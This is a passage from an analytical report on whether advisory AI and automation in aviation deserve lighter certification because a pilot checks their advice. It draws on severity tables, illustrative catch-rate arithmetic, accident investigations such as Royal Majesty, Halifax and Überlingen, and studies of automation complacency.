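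Low-criticality trials may also teach regulators little about harder cases. An FAA-sponsored team from the GE companies built a safety argument for a Level D system and found that the minor consequences of failure and the simple operating conditions limited its scope. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a hypothetical Level A system that steers an aircraft to the runway centre line after touchdown. The team chose this system more for convenience than for the danger involved, giving publishability nine times the weight of safety criticality when it scored the candidates.

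### The pilot as an assumption

None of these trials measured how often pilots caught wrong advice. The FAA has told industry to expect to provide evidence about the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, confidence, and sensitivity to small changes in input, and about the completeness of its data. A manufacturer could supply all of this without testing pilots in a simulator.

The hazard assessment takes the pilot into account. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), published by EASA and Daedalean, includes such an assessment for the traffic detector. It rates the same failures for a detector that advises a pilot and for one used in an autonomous aircraft. A threat here is another aircraft that could collide with the one carrying the detector.

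| Failure | Adviser to a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Announced loss, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Announced loss, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unannounced loss, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Unannounced loss, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Misleading output, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Misleading output, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

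This assessment is more demanding than the one for the runway sign display, whose developers rated all its failures minor. Even so, in every row but the first, the pilot's presence lowers the severity by one or two classes. Under the reference probabilities for large airplanes, each class lower raises the allowed failure probability by a factor of 100. In a chemical plant, a process engineer can ordinarily claim only a factor of ten in risk reduction for an operator who answers an alarm. The comparison is rough, because a severity class reflects more than the chance of a correct response.

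Cima and colleagues state that the lower ratings for unannounced failures assume the crew do not become less alert to traffic because the system is there, but they offer no measurements to support this. A manufacturer could test the assumption by letting pilots fly with the detector for some weeks, then disabling it without warning in a simulator. It could time how long both these pilots and pilots who have never used the detector take to see an approaching aircraft.

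## Whether a minor failure rating justifies a lighter standard

The case for certifying an advisory system to a lighter standard has four steps:

1. Wrong advice does harm only if someone follows it.
2. A competent operator checks the advice and rejects it if it is wrong.
3. Wrong advice is therefore a minor failure condition.
4. A system whose failures are all minor needs less assurance.

Bezzecchi and colleagues use this reasoning to explain the Level D rating of the Collins Aerospace cruise-level adviser, which "only provides recommendations with the pilot always in the loop".

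### What happens if the operator follows the advice

An advisory system cannot move a control itself, so it generally does harm only when someone follows its advice. The exceptions are missing and false alerts. A pilot who hears no traffic alert may fail to look out, and a false alert can distract a crew at a busy moment even if they reject it. For equipment that warns crews of failures, the FAA treats loss of the warning as a major failure condition unless the applicant can show otherwise, and it asks applicants to assess nuisance alerts.

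A bigger problem is that the claim ignores how much harm would follow if the operator accepted wrong advice. The cruise-level adviser and the runway sign display are both rated Level D, but they could lead to very different harm. If a pilot accepts a poor cruise level, the airplane will usually just burn more fuel, and a controller normally has to clear the change of altitude first. The main danger is a level too high for the airplane's weight, which would reduce its margin above the stall. If a pilot taxiing in fog believes a wrong sign, however, the airplane may enter a runway that another airplane is using. As long as something prevents excessive altitudes, the cruise-level adviser's minor rating would be reasonable even if pilots never checked its advice, but the sign display's rating depends almost entirely on pilots checking it.

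### Whether the operator can and will check

The FAA lets analysts assume that the crew will respond correctly to a failure only if the crew can recognise it. Misleading advice comes with no failure indication, so the crew can notice it only if it conflicts with something else they know or can see. A manufacturer that relies on the crew to catch misleading advice should therefore be able to name that other information and explain why the crew would look at it.

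The information also has to be available when the crew need it. The FAA tells analysts to usually assign a probability of 1 to conditions the airplane is designed for, such as flight in cloud. By the same logic, a manufacturer that expects pilots to check an advisory system by looking outside should assume that they sometimes can't, and should not lower its estimate of the risk by averaging in the hours flown in clear air.

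A check also misses errors in any data it shares with the advice. Two pilots who each enter the same wrong weight from a load sheet into a take-off calculator will get matching figures. The FAA lists the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems as a common cause of failure. It also counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If an operator catches 99% of the errors that an independent source would reveal, but 5% of all errors come from data shared by the advice and the check, the operator catches only 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of all errors. The number of uncaught errors is then almost six times what the 99% figure implies.

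An operator may also stop checking. The operator is then a backup that has failed without any indication, which the FAA calls a latent failure. If a latent failure in equipment could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, the FAA requires the designer to eliminate it if practical and otherwise limit how long it can last. One way to comply is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1 in 1,000. The FAA does not apply this limit to people, and airlines have no equivalent of a self-test to detect when a pilot has stopped checking.

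### A rating that assumes the behaviour it should test

Rating a failure as minor because the operator will check the advice is partly circular, since the FAA's definition of a minor failure condition already assumes that the crew can cope. EASA's definition, which Bentley (2024) reproduces for the training company Sofema Aviation Services, makes the same assumption. An analyst who assumes that the crew will catch wrong advice can therefore rate the failure as minor, and the applicant then does not have to do the detailed safety analysis that might have tested the assumption.

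FAA guidance contains a remedy for this. It asks applicants to identify and justify the assumptions behind any analysis. If they cannot validate a critical assumption, they should make the design or analysis more conservative, or show that the uncertainty does not materially affect the conclusions. The guidance also mentions over-reliance on crew action as a consideration for highly integrated systems.

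The minor rating fails this sensitivity test by a wide margin if following the misleading advice would have serious effects. The table assumes a system that gives misleading advice once in 1,000 flight hours, the reference rate for a minor failure condition. It compares the rate of errors that operators fail to catch with the limits for major failures (once in 100,000 hours) and hazardous failures (once in 10 million hours). The catch rates are illustrative.

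| Catch rate | Uncaught errors per hour | Compared with the major limit | Compared with the hazardous limit | Uncaught errors in ten million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 40 times | 4,000 times | 4,000 |
| 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 |
| 99% | 10⁻⁵ | Equal | 100 times | 100 |
| 99.99% | 10⁻⁷ | One hundredth | Equal | 1 |

The limits are approximate. The FAA accepts a result within a factor of two of the major limit and within a factor of three of the hazardous one, which would lower the necessary catch rates to 98% and 99.97%. Both rates are still very demanding for a person who has no particular reason to doubt the advice.

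A manufacturer could reply that many wrong outputs are harmless, and that if only one in ten occurs when following it would matter, a 90% catch rate is enough to meet the major limit. This is a fair point, but the FAA warns analysts to make sure that a failure and the condition they combine it with are independent, or to account for the connection. With machine learning, the two are often connected. A camera system may misread signs mainly in fog, when the pilot needs it most and is least likely to see the mistake.

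### Reliance changes with reliability

The table holds both the catch rate and the system's error rate fixed. In practice the two are likely to be linked, because people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the link is, but a simple comparison, again using illustrative catch rates, shows why it matters.

| | Less reliable system | More reliable system |
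|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Errors in 10,000 uses | 100 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors | 10 | 7 |

The second system is ten times as reliable, but only 30% fewer errors get past its users. If users of the first system had caught 95% of its errors, only five would have got through, and the second system would have been more dangerous despite being more reliable.

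This result undermines the minor rating, because analysts cannot apply a catch rate observed with a poor system to a good one. But it also means that a stricter standard may deliver less safety than its cost suggests, if operators check the better system less. This effect is limited because a catch rate cannot fall below zero. A system that is wrong once in a million uses will cause at most one uncaught error per million, whatever its users do. Authorities rely on this when they require strict assurance for collision avoidance software, whose advice pilots are trained to obey.

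### Fleets and changing use

At an error rate of one in 1,000 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet a wrong output about once every 15 months. A pilot who caught 99% of these errors would miss one every 125 years on average. Pilots would therefore get little practice at catching them and could not learn from experience that they were catching too few. But an airline with 100 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would see 300 wrong outputs a year. If its crews caught 60% of them, they would accept the other 120.

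These errors may not be spread evenly. If a learned model misreads one sign at one airport, every airplane that carries the model may misread it on each visit. An average over all flight hours would hide the danger at that airport. The FAA anticipates part of this problem, saying that if a failure condition arises only in certain operations or phases of flight, the applicant should meet the limit under those conditions, without averaging the risk over the whole flight.

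Several advisory systems can also cause problems in combination. An airplane with ten of them, each giving one wrong output in 1,000 hours, would give its crew a wrong output about every 100 hours. The FAA notes that failure conditions rated individually as minor or major may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination, and that the total number of failure conditions may affect how well a crew performs. A manufacturer that certifies a single product may not know what else the crew has to check.

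A system's use can drift from the purpose the authority approved. For instance, an airline might introduce software that offers optional advice on cruise levels, then try to save fuel by asking pilots to explain every rejection. The software and its failure rating would be unchanged, but pilots would have a new reason to accept its recommendations. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for and how anyone will detect misuse after deployment. The manufacturer often cannot control how misuse is detected, because the operating company writes the procedures.

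### Whether minor failures need less assurance

Level D may not be enough for a learned model, even if wrong advice is only a minor failure. The FAA relies on common industry practice, not calculation, to keep minor failures to no more than one per 1,000 hours. That is reasonable for conventional avionics, which manufacturers have built for decades. Neural network developers have no equally established practice, so the starting figure in the calculations above is an assumption.

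The rate of misleading outputs would not be especially hard to test. If a system ran for about 3,000 representative hours without a misleading output, its developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was no more than one per 1,000 hours. An authority could ask for this test even at the lightest level of assurance.

Researchers have done more to identify useful evidence than to settle how much of it each criticality level needs. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists evidence about a model's requirements, data, performance and integration. It does not cover how much evidence is enough for a given criticality, or how to determine and adjust the criticality.

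### The case for lighter standards

The main argument for lighter standards is proportionality. Time and money for assurance are limited, and a regulator that examines a fuel-saving aid as closely as a flight control computer will have less of both for the computer. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA calls proportionality "a cornerstone of the framework". The European Cockpit Association, as reported by Halldale, demands that AI meet the same standards as any other system. That demand is compatible with proportionality, because authorities grade conventional systems by severity too. Someone can fully accept proportionality and still think a particular advisory system has the wrong severity rating.

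Proportionality also lets regulators learn at low risk. The FAA's plan to start with lower-risk uses follows this logic, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency also sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as ways to gain early experience. This is a good reason to start with functions that would do little harm if pilots followed wrong advice, but not to rate a more dangerous function as minor so that it can be among the first.

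High costs can also keep useful equipment out of aircraft, which is why the FAA adopted a lighter policy on voluntary safety equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated European and American certification could make safety-improving AI uneconomic, including systems that find casualties in difficult conditions, detect unforeseen obstacles or spot mechanical faults early. Bezzecchi and both colleagues work for manufacturers that would save money if certification were cheaper, and they object mostly to doing the same work twice, which authorities could fix without lowering any standard. But the underlying concern is sound, because an aid can't prevent accidents if nobody can afford it.

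Comparison with the unaided operator makes the strongest case, because over-reliance and a large safety gain can occur together. Suppose that pilots without a traffic adviser miss 200 of every 1,000 aircraft that could collide with them, and that an adviser detects 950 of the 1,000. If pilots respond to every alert and keep looking out as carefully as before, they will miss a fifth of the other 50, or ten. If they stop looking out altogether, they will miss all 50, which is five times as many but still only a quarter of the 200 they missed without the adviser. These figures are also illustrative. The balance would be worse if the adviser created new dangers, for example by prompting a turn towards an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

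This comparison isn't routine under current rules, but some authorities are moving towards it. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers AI that supplements or replaces human decision-making. It asks developers to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, a developer may only have to show that the AI system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". The word "globally" suggests that the system could do worse in some situations if it did better in others. To use this test, a developer would have to measure how well people perform without the system, which the usual severity assessment does not require.

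EASA may go further. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, describes an idea called net safety benefit, under which an AI system that demonstrably made operations safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one. An EASA governance board would decide each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set floor. The essay contrasts this with traditional certification, which considers what happens when equipment fails and gives no credit for the lives it might save.

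The claim that pilots are safer with the system than without it is a better basis for a lighter standard than the mere presence of a pilot, because the applicant has to demonstrate it. But it can lead to double counting. Suppose that following some advice would be hazardous, which calls for Level B. An applicant might argue for Level C because the pilot will catch most errors, and then for Level D because pilots are safer with the system than without it. The second argument already includes the pilot's ability to catch errors, so the applicant would be counting it twice.

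### Four remedies

Regulators could respond to the weaknesses of the minor rating in several ways, which the table compares by the rate of misleading advice each would allow per flight hour.

| Approach | If following the advice would be major | If it would be hazardous | Evidence needed about the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor rating | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | A judgment that the crew will cope |
| Rate severity as if the operator followed the advice | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | None |
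| Cap the operator's credit at ten | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | Enough time and independent information to respond |
| Credit a measured catch rate, here 95% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Trials with wrong advice |
| Approve provisionally and monitor | 10⁻³ at first, then according to results | Same | Records from service |

Rating severity as if the operator followed the advice is the simplest approach, because nobody has to predict human behaviour. The precedent is the FAA's display guidance, under which analysts treat misleading data as though the crew believe it. The drawback is that systems whose users do check the advice get no benefit from that checking. The approach would also exclude any machine-learning adviser whose advice would be hazardous to follow, because EASA does not yet accept learned components at Level A or B.

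A cap on the operator's credit, such as the tenfold limit for alarm responses in process plants, gives some credit for checking without trusting it too far. But adjacent severity classes in aviation differ by a factor of 100, so a tenfold credit would not justify moving down a class. An applicant would be allowed a higher failure rate but would still have to do the work required at the more demanding assurance level. The cap is also arbitrary, and would be too generous for an operator who catches only 60% of errors.

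Measuring how often operators catch the system's errors replaces the convention with evidence. The obstacle is that the FAA does not consider it currently feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, although it accepts that applicants may need to confirm crew responses in a simulator in complex situations. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

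The number of wrong outputs in a trial limits the catch rate it can demonstrate. If pilots catch every wrong output, the developer needs 29 of them to be 95% confident of a catch rate above 90%. It needs 299 for a rate above 99%, and almost 30,000 for 99.99%. A developer could therefore support a tenfold credit with a modest simulator study and a hundredfold credit with a large one, but could not realistically support the catch rate that hazardous advice would require. Even a large trial would probably overstate the pilots' catch rate, because they would see more errors in an afternoon than in several years of normal flying.

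Provisional approval would collect the evidence in real use. The FAA already accepts a version of this for novel systems without enough validation data. The applicant begins with extra conservatism and may relax it once service data justify the change, for instance by lengthening the interval between checks. A provisional minor rating would instead start with the lenient standard and tighten it if the results were bad. The FAA's version is safer because the extra conservatism protects passengers from the uncertainty while the data come in.

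Several authorities support monitoring. EASA told Halldale that under its proposed rules organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The Military Aviation Authority wants continuing checks for evidence that a system is less safe than its developers argued. Such monitoring only helps if someone can identify the errors operators did not catch, which requires comparing the system's past advice with what was actually true. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA would also let systems gather data in "shadow operations", a term that normally means running a system without anyone acting on its output. This would show how often the advice is wrong, but not how often operators catch the errors, because nobody would be relying on the advice.

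Service data accumulate fast enough to test the limit for major failures but not the limit for hazardous ones. A fleet of 100 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need one year without an uncaught error to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such errors is no higher than one in 100,000 hours, and a century without one to show that it is no higher than one in ten million.

The most defensible arrangement would therefore base the requirement on how severe the effect of following wrong advice could be, and relax it only as far as trials or service records show that operators catch the errors. Where that effect could be hazardous, neither trials nor service records are adequate evidence, and the designer has to limit the harm in some other way. The Military Aviation Authority recommends design choices that make the AI less critical, such as conventionally developed monitors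 that keep the system's behaviour within bounds. In a cruise-level adviser, such a monitor could block any altitude too high for the airplane's current weight. The minor rating would then be correct whether or not the pilot checked the advice.

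## Accident investigations involving advisory systems

Accident investigators can often reconstruct, minute by minute, what an advisory system showed, what its users did and what else they could have checked. Their reports show in detail how trained people come to act on wrong information. None of the systems in the cases below used machine learning, and several worked as designed until a loose cable, an unsuitable setting or a mistyped number made their output misleading.

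### A ship's position without a satellite signal

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to a GPS antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed, and no longer allowed for wind and current. It gave a one-second series of chirps and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its own screen, in the chart room behind the main console. The map on the console looked the same as before. For more than 34 hours the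 ship drifted away from its route while the map showed it on track.

The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark. They expected a receiver without a satellite position to send blank fields. As a result, a loss of function that the receiver had reported became misleading output on the autopilot. The autopilot also steered by the false position, so the system did more than advise. The officers were still responsible for checking the position, as they would be with a purely advisory display.

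Two of the officers' checks could not have caught an error in the GPS position. An alarm compared the GPS receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but both used the same compass and speed data, so they agreed. The officers also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver.

The crew also had independent sources of navigational information. A separate radio navigation receiver, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the time of the grounding. The depth alarm was still set to zero, the setting for harbour. It would have sounded perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding if someone had set it to the usual three metres.

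The officers also interpreted what they saw to fit the map. The chief officer detected a radar target at the time, bearing and distance he expected for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The sun's glare kept him from confirming it by eye, and the target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. On the next watch, lookouts reported unexpected lights to the second officer, who acknowledged the reports but took no action. He never saw the next buoy, but more than an hour later he told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When a lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, he again took no action.

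The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on the automated features as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It thought the officers may have considered a second source of position unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. Operators who check a system less because it has been reliable are unlikely to catch a fixed share of its errors, but this one accident cannot show how much reliability reduces checking.

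The NTSB recommended that navigation systems compare positions from several independent receivers, and that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. It also recommended formal training and asked that an independent authority inspect and certify each installed system. Assessing each component separately would not have been enough, because the fault lay in how the receiver and the autopilot communicated.

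### Electronic charts that users had set up badly

An electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) shows a ship's position and planned route on a digital chart and can warn of dangers ahead. On 18 September 2013 the tanker *Ovit* ran aground on the Varne Bank, a charted shoal in the Dover Strait, while following its planned route. The damage was superficial, and the ship floated free on the rising tide.

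*Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, found that the ship's electronic chart system had correctly listed a risk of grounding on the Varne Bank on its route-checking page. An inexperienced third officer had planned the route without supervision and checked it by scrolling along the chart. Neither the master nor the officer on watch checked it afterwards. When investigators showed them the route-checking page, the ship's officers took the words "no alarms" near the bottom to mean that the route had no hazards, but the words referred to the system's input data.

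Several settings made the live warnings useless:

- The safety contour, a depth line that separates safe water from possibly unsafe water, was at the factory default of 30 metres. The company's formula gave (7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 metres, which the system would have rounded up to the 20-metre line on the chart. With the deeper setting, the ship crossed the contour routinely.
- The permitted distance from the planned track was zero, so the off-track alarm meant nothing.
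- A menu option had almost certainly disabled the alarm for crossing the safety contour, which international rules require.
- The audible alarm did not work, and the officers had sailed without it for a considerable time.
- The chart in use had a scale of 1:350,000, although one at 1:45,000 was available on board.

The officer on watch used the display only to see whether the ship was on its planned track. In a simulator reconstruction, the lights of the buoys marking the bank became visible at five nautical miles, about 25 minutes before the grounding. The lookout saw flashing lights but did not report them. A coastguard system detected the ship's approach, but an unqualified operator, busy on the radio with another vessel, cleared the alarm. After the ship stopped, the officer assumed the engines had failed and took 19 minutes to realise the ship was aground.

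The *Ovit* crew trusted the system's route line completely and ignored the warnings that should have made them doubt it. A single measure of trust in the equipment would not show that they relied too much on one part and too little on another. Asking the crew to trust the system less might have made them even more likely to ignore its warnings.

The ship grounded even though a classification society, an organisation that checks ships and their equipment against technical standards, had certified its chart system. The officers had completed general training and a course on that model. Ten days before the grounding, an industry inspector had described the ship's passage plan as well prepared. MAIB recommended annual performance checks of chart systems and a set of questions to help inspectors judge whether crews could use them. It also asked the manufacturer to make the safety contour setting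 more prominent and to ensure that its alarm worked.

A similar accident followed three years later. MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* (2017) describes a ship that ran aground off the English coast while following a plan on its chart system. The officer on watch had recently revised the plan and then monitored the ship's position on the same system. The shipping news site gCaptain (2017) reported MAIB's finding that the system's safeguards had been "overlooked, disabled or ignored". An officer who has just approved a route is poorly placed to discover that it is unsafe, especially when the same display is the main source of information.

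### Take-off speeds calculated from the wrong weight

Authorities rate take-off calculators as capable of only a minor failure condition because they expect crews to catch wrong figures. In two accidents, at Halifax in Canada and Melbourne in Australia, the crews did not catch them. In both, the crew entered too low a weight, and the software, working normally, returned speeds and thrust settings for a much lighter airplane.

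On 14 October 2004, a Boeing 747 freighter operated by MK Airlines ran off the end of the runway at Halifax, struck an earth bank and crashed, killing all seven people on board. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-244B (SF) 9G-MKJ, Thursday 14 October 2004*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) concluded that the crew had probably used the weight from their previous take-off, at Bradley airport in Connecticut. The airplane weighed about 240 tonnes at Bradley and about 354 tonnes at Halifax. TSB's *Reduced Power at Take-off and Collision with Terrain* reports that the laptop program opened with the information from its last use.

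The airline had two procedures that could have revealed the mistake. The captain was supposed to repeat the first officer's calculation, and the pilots were to compare the result with speeds from a separate printed chart. At the same engine rating and flap setting, the chart's speed for raising the nose was 160 knots at 350 tonnes and 131 knots at 240 tonnes. Anyone who looked up the correct weight would have seen a difference of almost 30 knots. In a summary of similar events, TSB's *Take-off Accidents* identifies failed or missing checks as a cause of the Halifax accident, together with the crew's failure to recognise that the airplane was performing abnormally.

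Circumstances made both kinds of detection harder. The Flight Safety Foundation (2006) reported that fatigue and darkness contributed, and that the darkness made it hard to judge the airplane's progress along the runway. The first officer had checked out of his hotel in Luxembourg more than 21 hours before the take-off. The captain was uncomfortable with computers and trusted colleagues to work with little supervision.

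The American and European guidance that MK Airlines had used required the aviation authority to approve how crews would use the software. The TSB found that Ghana's authority, which oversaw the airline, had no record of doing so. The airline had therefore benefited from the lighter treatment of the software without completing the operational approval that was meant to go with it.

At Melbourne on 20 March 2009, the first officer of Emirates flight 407 entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into a laptop. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011), traces the error through a series of checks.

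| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The captain reviews the laptop's figures | He misses the wrong weight, probably because of distractions in the cockpit |
| The pilots compare the laptop's weight with the one in the airplane's flight computer | They omit the comparison |
| The pilots compare the speeds entered in the flight computer with those written on the flight plan | The speeds match because both sets came from the laptop |
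| The first officer reads out the weights from the flight computer and the flight plan | He takes the discrepancy for a copying mistake and changes the written figure to 362.9 |
| The pilots compare the flight computer's figure for a weight-dependent speed with the laptop's | The figures are 265 and 225 knots, and the captain accepts them although they should agree within two knots |

The third check could not find the error because both figures came from the same source. The last two checks were independent, and each showed the crew evidence of the error. The first officer knew the correct weight, so he took the wrong figure for a writing error. The captain may have missed a difference of 40 knots because both numbers ended in five. The flight was a few minutes ahead of schedule, so time pressure does not explain these mistakes.

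The airplane's tail struck the runway when the first officer tried to raise the nose. The captain called for full thrust, and the airplane lifted off beyond the end of the runway, hitting a light and several antennas. All 275 people on board survived. The crew now had strong reason to suspect the figures. They noticed the wrong weight while preparing to land back at Melbourne, according to a presentation by ATSB investigator Ballard (2021).

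More rigorous software development would not have prevented either accident, because even a calculator with no faults gives the wrong speeds if the weight entered is wrong. The accidents are evidence against the assumption that cross-checks make such errors harmless. A design change could help more than another manual check. At Melbourne, for instance, the correct weight was already in the flight computer, so a calculator connected to it could have rejected the wrong weight when it was typed in.

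Investigators also proposed a defence for when every check has failed. After the Halifax accident, TSB (2006) recommended that large airplanes carry equipment that warns the crew during the take-off run if the airplane is accelerating too slowly. Transport Canada, the regulator, agreed with the aim but said it could not require a system that did not exist. The regulator set up a project team in 2007, but funding stopped in 2009, and it later left development to industry.

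In July 2025 EASA proposed requiring such equipment on certain large airplanes, and standards bodies were aiming to publish a technical standard in September 2026. TSB closed its recommendation in March 2026, almost 20 years after making it, and rated the response "Satisfactory in Part". Crews still had no certified system to warn them, but TSB judged the remaining risk to be low because calculation tools and procedures had improved. It acknowledged that these improvements had not eliminated the danger from wrong data.

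### A collision advisory and a controller who disagreed

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Both carried the collision avoidance system TCAS II. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the freighter's crew to descend. The freighter's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

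The Tupolev's crew should have relied more on TCAS, the automatic adviser, than on the controller. The controller could not see the TCAS advisories and misinformed the crew about the direction of the other airplane. But the crew's choice was more reasonable than it now appears. The German investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. They also criticised the air traffic control company for tolerating only one controller on duty at night.

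The Überlingen investigators recommended that pilots be required to follow a TCAS advisory whatever the controller says, and international rules later made this clear. The TCAS units on the two airplanes coordinate their advice so that one airplane climbs and the other descends. This protection fails if one crew weighs the advice and chooses differently. Independent judgment, which is the safeguard for a take-off calculator, can therefore be dangerous with a collision advisory. Telling users to be sceptical of automation would have been wrong for both crews at Überlingen.

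### Assumed pilot responses in the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the flight-control function involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, moved the horizontal tail by itself to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings activated it repeatedly on the accident flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS was not an advisory system, but the case is relevant here because the severity rating of MCAS depended on what pilots would do.

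Boeing had classed unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control system in normal flight as a major failure condition because it assumed pilots would recognise the tail movement and counter it. In September 2019 the NTSB criticised Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption, which reproduced the unwanted movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. In the accidents, the same fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that safety assessments account for how all such alerts affect pilots' responses.

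The same weakness could affect a test of an advisory system. If a manufacturer inserts one wrong recommendation into an otherwise normal simulator flight, pilots can check it against working instruments. A real sensor fault might corrupt both the recommendation and one of those instruments, and trigger alerts that compete for the pilots' attention. The simpler test would then overestimate how often pilots catch wrong recommendations.

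### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports cannot show how often operators catch a system's errors, because they leave out nearly all the occasions when operators caught an error or relied on correct advice. The number of accidents also reveals little about this rate. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that serious events involving wrong take-off data occurred at least once a year over about two decades, but noted that the true number could be higher because its data covered only reported or investigated events.

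Suppose airlines make 30 million flights a year and every uncaught error leads to a serious event. One such event a year would then be consistent with very different catch rates, depending on how often crews start with wrong data.

| Flights with wrong data | Errors a year | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 3 million | 10 | 90% |

These figures are illustrative. Choosing between the rows would require counting the errors that crews corrected before take-off, and those errors seldom appear in accident files.

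Hindsight can also make a warning seem clearer than it was. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had seen the letters "DR" many times during brief signal interruptions that ended harmlessly, but a reader who knows the ship was off course sees them as an obvious warning. Similarly, the chief officer's radar target appeared where and when he expected the buoy. To judge how clear a warning was, an investigator would need to know how often the same signal had appeared on safe voyages.

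Investigators also depend on incomplete or doubtful testimony. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* said he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions twice in the hours before the grounding and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with an error that reached 17 miles, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not made deliberate comparisons. Nobody survived the Halifax crash to explain who had used the laptop or what they had checked, so the explanation for the wrong weight is only probable.

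Accident reports also do not show whether operators would be safer without the equipment. A report on a grounding, for example, does not include the ships that avoided a shoal because an electronic chart displayed it.

Despite these limits, a single well-documented case can disprove a universal assumption. The captain who accepted 225 knots in place of 265 shows that analysts cannot assume a crew will always correct wrong take-off data. To estimate whether crews catch closer to 99% or 60% of errors, researchers need to know how many errors there were and how many the crews noticed. They can get both numbers by planting the errors themselves.

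## Laboratory and simulator experiments on complacency

In experiments with planted errors, researchers typically give people equipment that works well, keep them busy with other tasks, and make the equipment fail once or a few times. They then measure how many people notice the failure and how quickly. Some also record which instruments people consult, using either an eye-tracking camera or a display that hides each reading until someone clicks on it.

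### What counts as adequate checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

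After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. A trial in which pilots only judge an adviser's output would therefore probably overstate how often they catch its errors in flight. The experiment mainly compared steady with changing reliability, so it does not establish that people check a good system less than a poor one.

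A missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Suppose an operator has to read a gauge every ten minutes, and a fault shows on it for only two. An operator who takes every reading on time will catch about one fault in five. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this problem in 2000. They argued that researchers first need a standard of adequate checking, and that only people who check less than the standard requires are complacent. Many early experiments had no such standard, so researchers can measure a catch rate from them but can't tell whether the people or the task made it low.

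### Missed events and false messages

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 student volunteers perform a simple flight simulation. One group used ordinary instruments, and the other also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the computer made omission errors, missing events that it did not report, and commission errors, following recommendations that contradicted their training and other, accurate instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), their response rate was far below that of the students who relied on instruments alone.

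This comparison applies only to the occasions when the computer was wrong. It does not show whether the students would have been better off without the computer, since that also depends on how often it was right and how well they would have done by themselves in those cases.

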